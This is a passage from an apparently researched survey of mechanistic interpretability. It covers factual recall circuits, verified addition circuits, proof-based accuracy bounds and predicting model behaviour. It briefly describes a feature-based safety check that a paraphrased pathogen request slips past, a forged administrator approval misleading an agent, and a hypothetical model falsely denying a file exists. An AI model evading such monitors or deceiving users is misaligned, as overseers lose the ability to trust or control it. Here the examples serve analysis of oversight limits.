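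A stronger claim about storage is that single neurons hold facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in a model's MLPs. To find these neurons, they scored each neuron in the MLPs by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adding up the effect of each step on the probability of the right answer. When they suppressed the highest-scoring neurons, this probability fell.

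In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Grammatical number was as localised as many facts and was found in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but is not plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

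The small number of neurons is also partly a product of the method, because the search adjusts its threshold until between two and five remain. Changing these neurons often doesn't change the model's answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. In other researchers' tests, cited by Niu and colleagues, editing knowledge neurons changed the stated fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

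These results are evidence against the claim that a few neurons store a fact, but not against the claim that a larger part of an MLP does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) also tests claims about knowledge neurons, using GPT-2, and reports that the neurons route information instead of storing facts. Its detailed analysis covers the MLP in the final layer, so it provides little evidence about the early and middle layers, where most later accounts place the lookup.

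### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked how models retrieve facts instead of where they store them, partly because of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly. Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier ones over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, most in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, most in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

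Geva and colleagues then took the vector at the subject's last token in each layer, converted it into scores for possible next tokens, and kept the top 50. After removing common words, they found that the share of these tokens appearing in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced this share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. When the subject comes first in the prompt, the vector does not depend on the question, because each position receives information only from earlier ones.

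The measure is loose because a word can appear near a name without corresponding to a fact about the person or thing named. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The final step is extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's answer was the highest-scoring token in the attention output of at least one layer. The same was true of MLP outputs at the last position in 31.3% of prompts. When attention extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads were not just copying the highest-scoring token there.

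However, some attention heads may perform part of the lookup themselves, rather than only extract what MLPs have looked up. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights link a token of the subject's name to the answer.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this account as the canonical picture, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats recall through MLPs as empirically validated. But the evidence varies with the model and with the number of tokens in the subject's name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the causal effects are concentrated in early attention layers instead. When the subject is a single token, the effect also grows at the next token, where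 the relation begins. The paper suggests that a single token gives the model too few positions in which to accumulate information about the subject.

### Several routes to one answer

On the three-step account, the heads at the end use the relation to pick out the right attribute. A model could also reach the answer without any head picking it out. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads could raise everything associated with the Colosseum, while others raise the names of countries. These invented contributions to three logits show how that would work:

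| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts about ten relations, and found that groups of components can together favour the correct answer over all the alternatives even when no group does so alone. The paper calculated how much each head adds directly to each logit, and divided this amount among the tokens that the head attended to. It classed a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer came from the subject as from the relation. Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and mixed heads drew on both. MLPs at the last position formed a fourth mechanism, which raised the logits of many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct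 one.

Subject heads can promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. One of them still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promoted much the same countries whatever the subject, and patching in activations from other prompts for the most important ones didn't reduce performance on average. The model's output also shows traces of both groups. After the prompt about the Colosseum, Italy had the highest logit, followed by Albania, which is just another country, and Rome, which is linked to the subject.

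The choice of measure can hide half of this mechanism. If a researcher scores the example by the logit difference between Italy and Spain, the relation heads contribute 2 − 2 = 0 and seem irrelevant. Chughtai and colleagues point out that work on the indirect object circuit has the same gap. It compares two names, so it explains how the model ranks one name above the other, but not how the model produces a name at all.

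Chughtai and colleagues show that the routes exist, but they don't measure how much each one matters. They also admit that the boundaries they draw between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. Their method counts only direct contributions to the logits, so it would miss a head that works by changing what a later head does.

Later work has extended the additive account to facts that change over time, such as who leads a country. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes by which a date in the prompt affects the answer in four openly available models. In one, the date changes the representation at the subject's last token to fit that year. In the other, the final position attends to the date directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The contributions of the two routes add up, and the models use both on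 most prompts.

### Trying to read the lookup table

None of these accounts explains how the early MLPs turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and extracted five MLP layers from a pretrained language model. These layers take the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name and output a representation of the sport. This small network identified the correct sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered dataset.

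Even this simple task needs nonlinear computation. Suppose Ann Brown and Carl Diaz play basketball, while Ann Diaz and Carl Brown play baseball. A linear method would give each first name and surname a score and answer "basketball" if the two scores add up to more than zero. To classify the two basketball players correctly, the scores for Ann, Brown, Carl and Diaz must total more than zero, but to classify the two baseball players correctly, the same four scores must total zero or less. No set of scores can do both, so the network has to respond to combinations of names.

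Nanda and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations of how the network looks up facts, but thought they had mostly failed in their larger aim of reverse-engineering it. The task itself may be part of the reason. When a network adds, an intermediate result such as a carry is useful for many different sums, so researchers can identify it and test it on new ones. Recalling facts about an arbitrary list of athletes requires no intermediate result that has the same meaning for different athletes. A network can also spread many facts over the same neurons, leaving no neuron with a clear role. A complete description of the mechanism might then be almost as long as the list of facts.

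Locating the lookup has been easier than explaining it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the probing experiment on three newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Probes for the sport became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. But in these models, attention heads after layer 2 also affected the representation of the sport, so the early MLPs may not do the lookup alone. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead constructed MLPs that store chosen facts. Their construction shows one way an MLP can act as a lookup table, but they say it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

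### Paraphrased, reversed and multi-step questions

A circuit that looks up a fact, and not just a familiar string of words, should usually work however someone phrases the question. ROME's edits worked when Meng and colleagues reworded the relation, but did worse when Niu and colleagues reworded other parts. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues also cite Yao and others, who found that edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time but to questions about the fact's consequences only about 50% of the time, such as which city a person studied in after an edit changed their university.

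Edited models do even worse on reversed questions. After Niu and colleagues edited a model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They take such failures as evidence that the edited weights don't hold knowledge. However, unedited language models trained on "A is B" also often fail to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores the two directions separately, so changing both takes two edits. On that view, the failure shows that the lookup runs in one direction, like finding numbers by name in a telephone directory.

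Chughtai and colleagues tentatively explain why a model trained on "A is B" may not learn "B is A". The circuit they describe builds up information on A's tokens and then extracts B from it. They suggest that training on "A is B" strengthens these steps but not a circuit that starts from B, though they call their evidence indirect and suggestive.

Multi-step questions test whether one retrieved fact can serve as the input to another lookup. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas among the intermediate steps leading to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't rely only on the two steps. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through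 Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues report that models sometimes take shortcuts instead of recalling the facts a reasoning question requires, and that strengthening recall improves their answers. But they measure recall through knowledge neurons, so their interpretation depends on a disputed method.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The same researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. They found features that promote declining and are active by default. When the prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features respond to the name and suppress them, and the model answers "basketball". When the prompt names an invented person, Michael Batkin, the features for declining stay active, and the model answers that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated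 the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

This mechanism can misfire on a familiar name if the model lacks the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous paper that he hadn't written. The researchers suggest that the model recognised his name well enough to stop declining, then produced a plausible guess. The evidence comes from a small number of prompts, and other mechanisms may also produce invented answers. But it shows that a model can recognise a subject without recalling a particular fact about it. Disabling the recognition features could stop the model from saying "basketball", even though those features don't encode Jordan's sport.

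### Distinguishing lookup from the parts around it

If certain early MLPs look up an athlete's sport, a probe for the sport should do poorly just before these MLPs and well just after them. Because these facts are arbitrary, a probe trained on some athletes can't work out what sport others play, unless their names contain clues. So if it succeeds on athletes left out of its training, the network must have supplied the answer. A probe on an addition circuit, by contrast, might compute the sum itself from the operands.

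The probe can't show which components in those layers supplied the sport. To check whether the MLPs did, the researcher can replace their input with their input for another athlete, while holding everything else fixed. If the MLPs look up the sport, their output should now represent the second athlete's sport. A relation head would fail this test because it promotes the same sports for everyone, and so would a recognition feature, because it responds the same way to any two famous names. A head that only carries the sport could pass, but only if its input already contained the sport, which the first test checks.

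A more direct test would be to train a copy of the model on one invented fact, letting training change any of the weights, then transfer the changed weights to the original model one component at a time. In a ROME edit, by contrast, the researcher chooses in advance which layer will hold the fact. If the fact transfers with one MLP's weights but not with other components' weights, that MLP stores it. If it transfers only when several layers' weights are moved together, the researcher should attribute the lookup to those layers jointly. The test would still leave some doubt about older facts, because a model may store a fact added late in a different place from those it learned during its original training.

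## From a circuit's function to meeting a specification

Suppose researchers have established that a circuit in a language model adds, and the model's specification requires correct sums. To conclude that the model meets the specification, they need five more premises, each of which could be false.

1. The circuit is right on every input the specification covers. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task was right on all binary inputs, but it failed on real numbers when one gap was more than 199 times the other.
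2. The circuit receives the right input. A German invoice might write 1.250 for one thousand two hundred and fifty. If earlier layers encode this as one and a quarter, the circuit will correctly add the wrong number.
3. Later components use the circuit's output. Llama-3.1-8B seems to get some sums right and then name the wrong month.
4. No other component overrides the output. If a prompt claims that 327+475 is 702, heads that copy from the prompt may raise the logit for 702 by more than the circuit raises the logit for 802.
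5. The specification asks for what its writers wanted. Someone who adds 50 minutes to 1:20 wants 2:10, but a model that follows the instruction "output the sum of the two numbers" might output 170.

Patching and faithfulness tests can show whether the model uses the circuit's output and whether anything else outweighs it, but only on the prompts researchers try. Tests of the circuit itself have the same limit, which matters most when the circuit fails only on rare inputs.

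### Carries that random tests miss

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers to add. They call a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested every edge case, and have measured an accuracy of 99.9999%. They call a circuit "verified" when experiments support their account of what it does, without requiring proof that the account is correct.

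The rarest edge case for five-digit addition is a sum like 55555+44445. The units produce a carry and every other column sums to 9, so the carry passes through every column and the answer is 100000. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit. An earlier one-layer model was right about 99% of the time but failed on 77778+22222, where the carry passes through four columns.

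If all the digits are random, two digits sum to ten or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The share of five-digit sums in which a carry travels from the units to the front is therefore

0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045, or 0.0045%

A test on 10,000 random sums would include none of these about 64% of the time. Quirke and colleagues put their share lower, at 0.002%, which would raise the chance of missing them all to 82%. With ten-digit numbers, only about one sum in 2.2 billion has a carry that runs from the last digit to the first. A ten-digit model could get every such sum wrong and still easily meet the 99.9999% accuracy requirement.

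A tester who knows the mechanism knows which sums to try. According to Quirke and colleagues, the model puts each pair of digits into one of three categories. A pair that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, a pair that sums to 8 or less never does, and a pair that sums to 9 produces one only if it receives one. The model then combines the categories to find where the carries go.

For five-digit numbers, there are 3⁵ = 243 patterns of categories, and a tester can try one sum for each. Another 900 sums cover every pair of digits in every column, with and without an incoming carry. That makes 1,143 sums instead of ten billion, and they include every length of carry chain.

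These tests are enough only if the model treats all pairs in a category alike. If it handled 4+5 differently from 3+6 in the hundreds column, a test with one pair would not cover the other. Quirke and colleagues have some evidence for the categories. They found nine places in the model where activations clustered by category, and they checked the roles of individual heads and MLPs by ablation. Their account of how the MLPs combine the categories is partly conjecture. They tested and rejected two other algorithms before settling on this one, so the account didn't simply confirm what they expected. They later found the same algorithm in seven more models, which added numbers of up to ten digits.

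They then copied a trained addition model into larger, otherwise untrained models and trained these on both addition and subtraction. In one of the larger models, 42 of the 48 inserted parts (each a head or MLP at one token position) contributed to addition, and 40 contributed to subtraction with a positive answer. This reuse could save a lot of work, but training changed the inserted weights, and attempts to keep them fixed lowered accuracy. The evidence about the original adder therefore doesn't automatically apply to its altered copy. Quirke and colleagues claim only to have made progress towards showing that the combined models are known-good.

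### Proving a lower bound from the weights

The 1,143 sums are an adequate test only if the account of the mechanism is true. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such an account to design a short calculation that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the account is wrong.

In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and the head copies what it attends to.

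A proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number, b, from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the length of the proof depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues shortened the calculation in stages:

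- They showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To cover (10, 63, 20, 5), for example, the program checks sequences that mix 63 and 5 with only 10s or only 20s. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 10s and 20s can't mislead the model more than the worse of the two would alone.
- They then used the finding that attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. This lets the program treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present.

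| What the program checks | Operations | Lower bound on accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Understanding shortens the proof because one calculation can replace many separate cases. A more accurate explanation also tightens the bound, because wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to use the most harmful value, a substitution that Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. The proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for the models in which this was closer to the truth, even though the proofs were the same length.

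A bound of this kind covers several of the premises because it applies to the whole model's output, which already reflects any badly encoded inputs, unused results and interference from other components. The specification, "output the largest number", is also clear enough that few people would dispute its meaning.

A proven accuracy bound can still leave room for failures on rare inputs, though. A bound of 95.31% allows for failure on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the model actually fails on about 13,000. With an equally good bound, an addition model could still fail on every input with a long chain of carries. Ruling that out would require either a bound extremely close to 100% or a separate proof for the rare cases.

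The main obstacle to proving that longer computations meet a specification is the part of the model that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 small unexplained effects can each change a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 3 before these effects are added, the model is almost always right, but the proof can't rule out that they change the answer.

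Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single attention head, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When they approximated each matrix separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting bound was trivial. They avoided this only by working with the matrices' actual product. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

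### Explanations graded by their proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to a dispute about mechanism. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combined elements of both, then tried to turn explanations into proofs in four steps:

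1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which this network's logit for the right answer exceeds every other logit.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's logits could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is 5 and the possible reduction is 3, the real network must answer correctly. If the possible reduction is 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. Under the new explanation, the idealised network has the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to calculate it.

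The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For most of the others, the bound was close to zero. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not fit the explanation. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network.

That earlier explanation had passed some causal tests, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network the explanation could not describe, the results also favoured it. The tests had therefore provided little support for it. A false explanation is less likely to pass a test based on proof by accident, because it can weaken the bound but never make it incorrect. Methods that search for a match between a network and an algorithm lack this important advantage, since a flexible enough search can produce the match itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge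 that failing to prove a good bound is weaker evidence, because the explanation may be right and the proven bound looser than necessary.

Earlier work on networks that add by rotating points on circles had shown what the MLP produces but not how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve. According to Wu and colleagues, this made it possible to bound the error in linear time.

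Another response to unexplained effects is to estimate a network's average output instead of its worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for MLPs with random weights. Trained MLPs are harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. The paper suggests that finding this structure may require information about how the network developed during training.

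### Guarantees for larger networks

Other researchers have extended guarantees to larger networks by proving less about them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's under any small change to the pixels of a given set of images. They join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, then check the tolerance with a verifier, a program that calculates the range of possible outputs.

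They compared this with an ordinary search, which checks only the images themselves. Its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits did so in all cases and were only slightly larger on average, but they took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the others.

Widening what a guarantee covers can also make the circuit larger. For a network of 31 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, the certified circuit had about 16 neurons. When Hadad and colleagues made the region the guarantee covered five times wider in every direction, the circuit grew to almost 29. A guarantee about a circuit is of little use if the circuit is nearly the whole network. The guarantee also establishes only that the circuit matches the network, so if the network misclassifies a traffic sign,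 the certified circuit does too.

For language models, the certified regions are extremely small. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated whether an attention head in GPT-2 keeps attending most to the same token when the vectors that represent the tokens change slightly. They tested two heads that Wang and colleagues had both labelled duplicate token heads in the indirect object circuit, and found that one was stable and the other fragile. With no change to the vectors, the first head attended as expected on all 60 prompts and the second on 36. For changes of up to 0.0005, the certificate held on all 60 prompts for the first head and on one prompt for the second.

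But a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other prompt that anyone could type. Beyond the first layer, the calculation is also not a proof, because it relies on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexamples.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the model it stands in for. Current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through a complete language model, so they check each layer separately. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a computer-checked theorem to combine the errors of separate blocks into a bound for the whole model. If no block can enlarge an error, the bound is the sum of the blocks' errors. If each block can double an error, an error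 of 0.01 in the first of 20 blocks could exceed 5,000 by the end.

| Work | Largest model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer, about 8,300 parameters | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Wu and colleagues | Network with one hidden layer | Accuracy on all inputs |
| Hadad and colleagues | Image classifier with 72 filters | Match between circuit and network near given images |
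| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Stability under tiny changes to token vectors, partly based on sampling |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 and other small language models | Match between a layer and its stand-in |
| *BlockCert* | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Combined error, calculated from measured block errors |

Only the two smallest kinds of network have proofs about correct answers on the whole domain. The rows for larger models concern stability or agreement between two computations, and a stable model can still give wrong answers.

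Hadad and colleagues are optimistic because verifiers are improving quickly, and any improvement lets their method handle more. Proof also has no obvious substitute when failures are too rare for random tests to find and nobody understands the mechanism well enough to look for them directly. Even a failed proof can be informative, since failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to the networks they had misunderstood.

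There are good reasons to doubt that this will extend to whole language models. Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so all known methods can take a very long time in the worst case. A proof also has to allow for the worst case of every unexplained effect, and larger models have more of these. Finally, a proof about accuracy needs a precise description of the inputs and the right answers, which exists for addition but not for conversation. The best prospects are probably small components with exact tasks, such as an adder that developers keep separate from the rest of a system. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding can fail unexpectedly, and a proof about one component could easily give false confidence in the whole model.

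### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers also write specifications that no program can check directly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, both mostly in ordinary language. In these documents, the developers ask a model to be honest, for example, or to act only within the scope that someone has authorised. Researchers have no agreed way to translate these words into activations. To apply a claim about a circuit to such a specification, they need a bridging claim that connects the two, and people can reasonably dispute that bridging claim.

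Suppose researchers find a circuit that stops a model from making a statement whenever a certain direction is active. To conclude that the model is honest, they must also claim that the direction is active whenever the model takes the statement to be false, and that honesty means not asserting what one takes to be false.

Experiments can partly test the claim about the direction. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track what the model takes to be false or what most people would call false. Researchers can distinguish these by using common misconceptions, where the two differ. But it is less clear what it means for a network to take something to be false. For example, Gemma 2 2B got some sums wrong although probes could recover the right first digit. One person might say that the model knew the right answer and misreported it, and another that it had some useful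 information and made a mistake. More patching would show how the error arose, but not which description to use when judging whether the model was honest.

The claim about honesty concerns the specification. A model can mislead someone while saying only true things, and it can write false sentences in a novel without lying. Anyone who equates honesty with the behaviour of this circuit has to explain why these cases don't count, or add claims to cover them.

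"Within authorised scope" raises another difficulty, because authorisation depends on facts outside the network. Suppose an AI agent reads a message saying that the administrator has approved access to a database. The agent's activations are identical whether the message is genuine or a word-for-word forgery, but the agent has permission only if it is genuine. So even a perfect account of the circuit couldn't show that the agent stays within its authorised scope. It could show at most that the agent acts within the scope that its inputs describe.

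A bridging claim also has to hold when people reword their requests. Ladner and Althoff describe a safety check that reads a model's active features and blocks a request when they concern cultivating a pathogen. After a minor paraphrase, the dominant features concerned workplace culture, and the check would have let the request through. In five families of language model, they replaced a single word with a synonym, choosing the one that did the most damage. The overlap between the 20 most active features before and after averaged between 0.37 and 0.79, where 1 means no change. Some of this may reflect real changes in the models, whose predicted next word also changed for 21% of such paraphrases. The safety check fails either way, because the request is as dangerous as before but the feature no longer shows it.

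Circuit evidence can still help decide whether an ordinary word like "dishonest" applies to a model. If a model tells a user that a file doesn't exist while a well-tested feature indicates that the model has just read it, most people would call this evidence of dishonesty. The bridging claim is easier to defend in a clear case like this than as a general definition.

One can also replace the vague requirement, "within authorised scope", with a narrow one, such as "the agent never writes outside this folder". Ordinary software can enforce the narrow rule without any knowledge of circuits. But an agent that obeys it could still email the folder's contents to a stranger, so the people who wrote the original requirement would have to decide what else they meant.

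## Predicting behaviour from a mechanism

The surest way to find out what a model outputs on a given input is to run it. Running the flawed adder on 327+475 shows that it answers 702, and this requires no knowledge of how it carries. Knowing the mechanism helps most when running the model isn't enough, such as when there are too many possible inputs to try, when nobody can check the answers, when the model will be trained further, or when it misbehaves so rarely that tests miss it, as random sums can miss the flawed adder's errors on chained carries.

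Researchers can use a mechanism to predict the effect of an intervention, the model's answer to a new input, its behaviour after further training, or the absence of some behaviour. The evidence is much better for predictions about interventions than for predictions that a behaviour is absent.

### The effect of an intervention

Researchers have often predicted the effects of interventions correctly. When Feucht and colleagues moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions from a component's supposed role, including which later quantities should change and which should not. If a component supposedly signals a carry into the hundreds, but switching it on also changes the tens and units, it probably does something else.

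Most results on how an edit changes behaviour are averages over many prompts. Suppose an edit raises the number of refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 60 to 80. It may have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals, or 30 harmful answers into refusals and 10 refusals into harmful answers. Researchers can tell which happened by rerunning each prompt with the edit. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt also depends on what is held fixed. With self-repair, for example, the effect of ablating a head depends on whether the outputs of later heads can change in response.

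An effect can also fail to carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's weights that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A common pattern was generalising from a single set of prompts. They caution that some of these apparent overclaims may just reflect conventional wording.

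### Whether a new answer is right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a known mechanism can help predict when a model's answer is correct. The experiments cover five tasks and mainly use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The mechanisms are well understood for the indirect object task and for PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. They are only partly known for the other three tasks, which involve recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following instructions.

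The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task, such as translating them or adding typos. They selected changes that lowered the model's accuracy. For example, rewording the indirect object prompts lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%.

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using its known mechanism. Suppose the model answers "Mary" to a reworded prompt in which Mary is the first of two names. If it used the known mechanism, the variable that stores the correct name's position should hold "first". Huang and colleagues locate this variable with distributed alignment search, then copy its value into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answers correctly. The score is based on how reliably the model then outputs whichever name comes first in those prompts.

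The expected result generally comes from the model's own answer, so the correct answer isn't needed. For the indirect object task, however, Huang and colleagues say they infer the position from either the model's answer or the prompt. Inferring it from the prompt amounts to solving the task, which would make the prediction unnecessary and could inflate the score.

The other method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value on familiar prompts. The classifier's confidence on a new prompt is the predicted chance that the answer is right. This avoids the extra runs that counterfactual simulation requires.

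They compared these methods with two baselines. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its output tokens. The other was a probe that read activations chosen without regard to the mechanism and was trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They also trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables.

For each task, the table shows scores on familiar prompts, then scores after one of the two changes tested. A score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

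| Method | Prices, new currency format | Indirect object, another language | Facts, different examples in the prompt | Exam questions, added distractor | Instructions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.74 |
| Probe at the prompt's last token | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.65 |
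| Probe on the causal variables | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.94 → 0.65 |
| Value probing | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the probe at the last token was often as good as any other method, but its score for prices fell almost to chance when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings. On average, it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. Its lead was large for prices and indirect objects but small for exam questions, where the only known mechanism was one that all multiple-choice questions share. Knowing where the variable is stored wasn't always enough to predict behaviour, since the probe on the causal variables also did poorly on prices in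 a new format.

These results are good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can help on unfamiliar inputs. But the method works only after the model has answered, so it can flag a doubtful answer but not predict one. Huang and colleagues also tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a smaller share of its warnings would be correct where wrong answers are rarer. A score might, for example, catch 80% of wrong answers and flag 25% of right ones. If the model is right 91% of the time, as it was on prices in the new format, 1,000 answers would include 90 wrong ones, and the score would flag 72 of them. It would also flag about 228 right ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

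A variable that clearly affects the output can still be a poor predictor of whether the output is correct. Huang and colleagues found this for some representations in early layers, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model can represent both numbers in an addition problem correctly and still get the sum wrong.

### Reaching the same variables

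Geiger and colleagues argue that an implementation can predict new behaviour only if the network maps new inputs onto the same variables. In PriceTag, these variables record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. If the model converts a price in lira into the right values of these variables, the rest of the algorithm should produce the right answer. If it doesn't, the algorithm can still perfectly describe how the model handles dollars, but it won't predict the answer for lira.

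This is also why it matters how an algorithm is implemented. We have no reason to expect the contrived translations that Sutter and colleagues proved possible to map an unfamiliar input correctly. Geiger and colleagues think prediction is more likely to succeed when the variables are native to how the network works. In support, they cite a result that Huang and colleagues obtained using only linear translations.

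A claim that a model will handle a new kind of input needs evidence both that the mechanism is correct and that the input reaches it. Counterfactual simulation can provide evidence that an input reaches the mechanism, but only for one input at a time.

### Reading activations without a known mechanism

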